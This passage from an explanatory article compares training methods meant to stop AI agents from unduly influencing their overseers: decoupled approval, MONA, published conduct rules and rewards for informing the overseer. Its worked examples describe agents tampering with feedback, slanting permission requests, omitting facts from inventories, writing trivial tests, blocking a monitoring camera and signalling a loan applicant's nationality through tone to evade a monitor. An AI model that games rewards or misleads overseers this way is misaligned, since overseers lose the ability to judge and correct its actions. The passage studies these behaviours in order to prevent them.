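| Ordinary training with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
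| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary training with feedback the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The 6% in the last row is tampering that earned the agent nothing, so decoupled approval did as well as could be expected. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from using approval and optimizing one action at a time, and decoupling accounted for the rest. In a second version of the algorithm, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%. The approval in these tests came from a neural network that had already learned the task from reliable rewards. A busy manager would judge less accurately and would have to imagine the results of actions the agent never took.

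The guarantee fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise ratings only for similar actions. Suppose the agent also uses the flattering report to argue that flattering reports are best, which adds 10 points to the ratings of flattering reports alone. If the agent sends such a report with probability p, flattering reports get an average rating of 1 + 10p and plain ones still get 5. Training favors flattery once p exceeds 0.4. The researchers suggest that training might still work if such actions stay rare enough, but leave this for future work.

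A slanted request for permission often raises approval only for the kind of action it describes. Calling the backups "stale", for example, makes the manager more willing to approve deleting backups, but not other actions. The manager also has to read a proposed request to rate it, so the wording can mislead them even if the agent never sends it. Decoupled approval is therefore better suited to an agent that flatters its raters or interferes with the rating system than to one that leaves facts out of a request.

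### Training one step at a time

An agent can also influence an approval long before it asks for one. The storage agent might draw up an inventory that leaves out the closed office's accounts, then use that inventory a week later to support its request for an exemption. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", that removes the reward for this kind of preparation.

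Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its total reward over a whole task, so an early action can earn credit for later rewards it leads to. MONA gives each action credit only for its immediate reward. To keep the agent from becoming shortsighted, an overseer adds a rating of how useful the action seems for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

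Suppose the exemption is worth 10 points to the storage agent, and the overseer rates the inventory before anyone uses it.

| Inventory | Overseer's rating | Chance of a later exemption | Score in ordinary training | Score in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5 | 0.2 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 |
| Leaves out the accounts | 4 | 0.7 | 4 + 7 = 11 | 4 |

Ordinary training favors the incomplete inventory because it leads to the exemption, whereas MONA favors the complete one without requiring the overseer to work out what the agent was planning.

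Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, so it scored well with bad code. The model trained with MONA scored lower during training but did better on independent tests. The third setting was a simple grid in which the agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole. An agent trained to look far ahead blocked the camera watching the hole so it could score twice, while the MONA agent pushed in one block as intended.

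The second setting most resembles a request for permission, because it involves framing. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone.

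In one example, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary said she had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary said she had very little disposable income. The MONA-trained model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

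The overseer's rating must not depend on outcomes. In a variation on the loan test, the researchers based the rating on the decision a separate, fixed model made after reading the summary. The trained model learned to sway that model through tone, even though it was still optimizing one step at a time. Rating the storage agent's inventories by whether they led to exemptions would create the same problem.

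MONA doesn't prevent influence within a single step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to control the rating of its current action. If the overseer can't tell that an inventory is incomplete and prefers the shorter one, MONA will train the agent to favor the shorter one too. MONA also doesn't prevent a slanted request that the manager approves as soon as they read it, because that takes only one step. The researchers advise keeping steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. They also warn that this kind of influence can become more likely if the agent explains its action before the overseer rates it, although an overseer often needs an explanation to judge the action at all.

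An agent trained with MONA also misses good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled experts, who later recognized it as brilliant. A MONA agent would probably not learn such a move, because an overseer would have rated it badly beforehand. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because those systems could still do only limited harm. They thought it might be worthwhile where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable, or for much more capable systems.

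### Published rules of conduct

Developers also train their models to follow instructions about how to behave. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behavior the company wants from its general-access Claude models. The document's highest priority is that Claude should not undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it. According to Anthropic's summary, the document also sets high standards of honesty for Claude.

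OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, says that models should use good judgment where their instructions run out while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes two of the spec's core values. Honesty and transparency mean being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

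The second value matters for requests that mislead without lying. The request to "remove stale backups", for example, leaves the manager less able to choose. The 2025 version of the Spec was more explicit about this. It listed ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes, including controlling side effects, staying within bounds, and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions (OpenAI, 2025).

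Both companies leave much of the decision about when to ask permission to the model's judgment. In an earlier explanation of the Spec, OpenAI wrote that agents are expected to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world. An agent following this advice has to decide which effects are serious enough to raise with the user. Examples could help, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticizes many of the new ones because several considerations already point to the same answer. These examples therefore give little guidance on hard cases, such as which facts a short request can safely leave out.

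A rule has an effect only if training makes the model follow it in situations the training didn't cover. A storage agent trained on thousands of deletion requests might learn to mention unique files but still leave an important condition out of a request to sign a contract. Anthropic's constitution acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it, and Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use. So a company can't assume its agent will disclose a fact just because a published rule says it should.

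### Keeping the useful information

Path-specific scoring removes a reason for an agent to mislead its overseer, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to inform the overseer, which conduct rules require. Suppose opening the backups to see what they contain would use computing time that lowers the storage agent's score by 0.1 points. The agent would score 6.8 if it sent a request without looking, and 6.7 if it looked and reported the closed office's accounts, so although it has no reason to hide the accounts, it has no reason to look for them either.

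The loss is greater when the agent already shares the overseer's goals. In Tong's oversight game, the warehouse robot gained from warning the operator because a warning could prevent an accident. If the designers scored the robot as if its warnings never changed the operator's decision, each warning would still cut its score by 100 points for time and interruption, but the robot would get no credit for preventing the accident, so it would stop giving warnings.

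One remedy is to reward the agent for informing the manager, whatever the manager decides. In the causal diagram, this adds a chain from the request to the reward that doesn't pass through the manager's judgment. Suppose the company builds a practice archive and plants ten important facts in it, five for deletion and five against. The agent earns 0.1 points for each fact it reports, on top of its path-specific score.

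| What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|
| Doesn't open the backups | 6.8 |
| Opens them and reports only the five facts in favor of deletion | 6.8 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 7.2 |
| Opens them and reports all ten facts | 6.8 − 0.1 + 1.0 = 7.7 |

The agent now does best by reporting everything, even if this makes the manager refuse. But a reward for each fact would also encourage long requests, and the agent could mention the accounts on page 212, where the manager might miss them. The company could instead give several readers who have no say in the decision a few minutes to read the request, then test what they learned. The agent would then gain from writing a clear request, and lose if it left the readers with a false impression.

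This reward suits the definition of undue influence because it depends on the overseer's understanding, not on approval. But the company can check the readers' answers only where it already knows the facts, so the agent would have to carry its thoroughness over from practice archives to real ones. If it could tell them apart, it might be thorough only on the practice ones. The designers would also have to decide which facts are important, and could overlook a kind that matters.

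Approval-based training can also reward useful information, as long as the raters know enough to value it. A rater who had read the practice archive could give a high rating to an inventory that included the accounts. The rater's knowledge matters more here than how far ahead the agent plans, because a rater who hasn't seen the files may prefer a neat summary to a complete one.

| Proposal | Undue influence it leaves | Does the agent gain by informing the overseer? | What it gives up |
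|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | Habits and accidental effects | No, unless the designers reward it separately | Any gains that depend on changing the overseer's judgment |
| Decoupled approval | Persuasion that favors one kind of action | Yes, if raters recognize useful information | Little reward in the apple test, but raters must judge actions that never happened |
| MONA | Persuasion within a single step | Yes, if raters recognize useful information | Good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand |
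| Rules of conduct | Whatever training fails to change | The rules ask for it, but the agent may not gain from it | Some speed, if the agent asks more often and explains more |

None of the four does everything the storage manager needs. A path-specific objective combined with a separate reward for informing the overseer comes closest in theory, but the studies above didn't test that combination. It would also make the agent less useful when the manager wrongly rejects a much better plan the agent has found, because the agent would gain nothing by arguing for the plan beyond setting out the facts.
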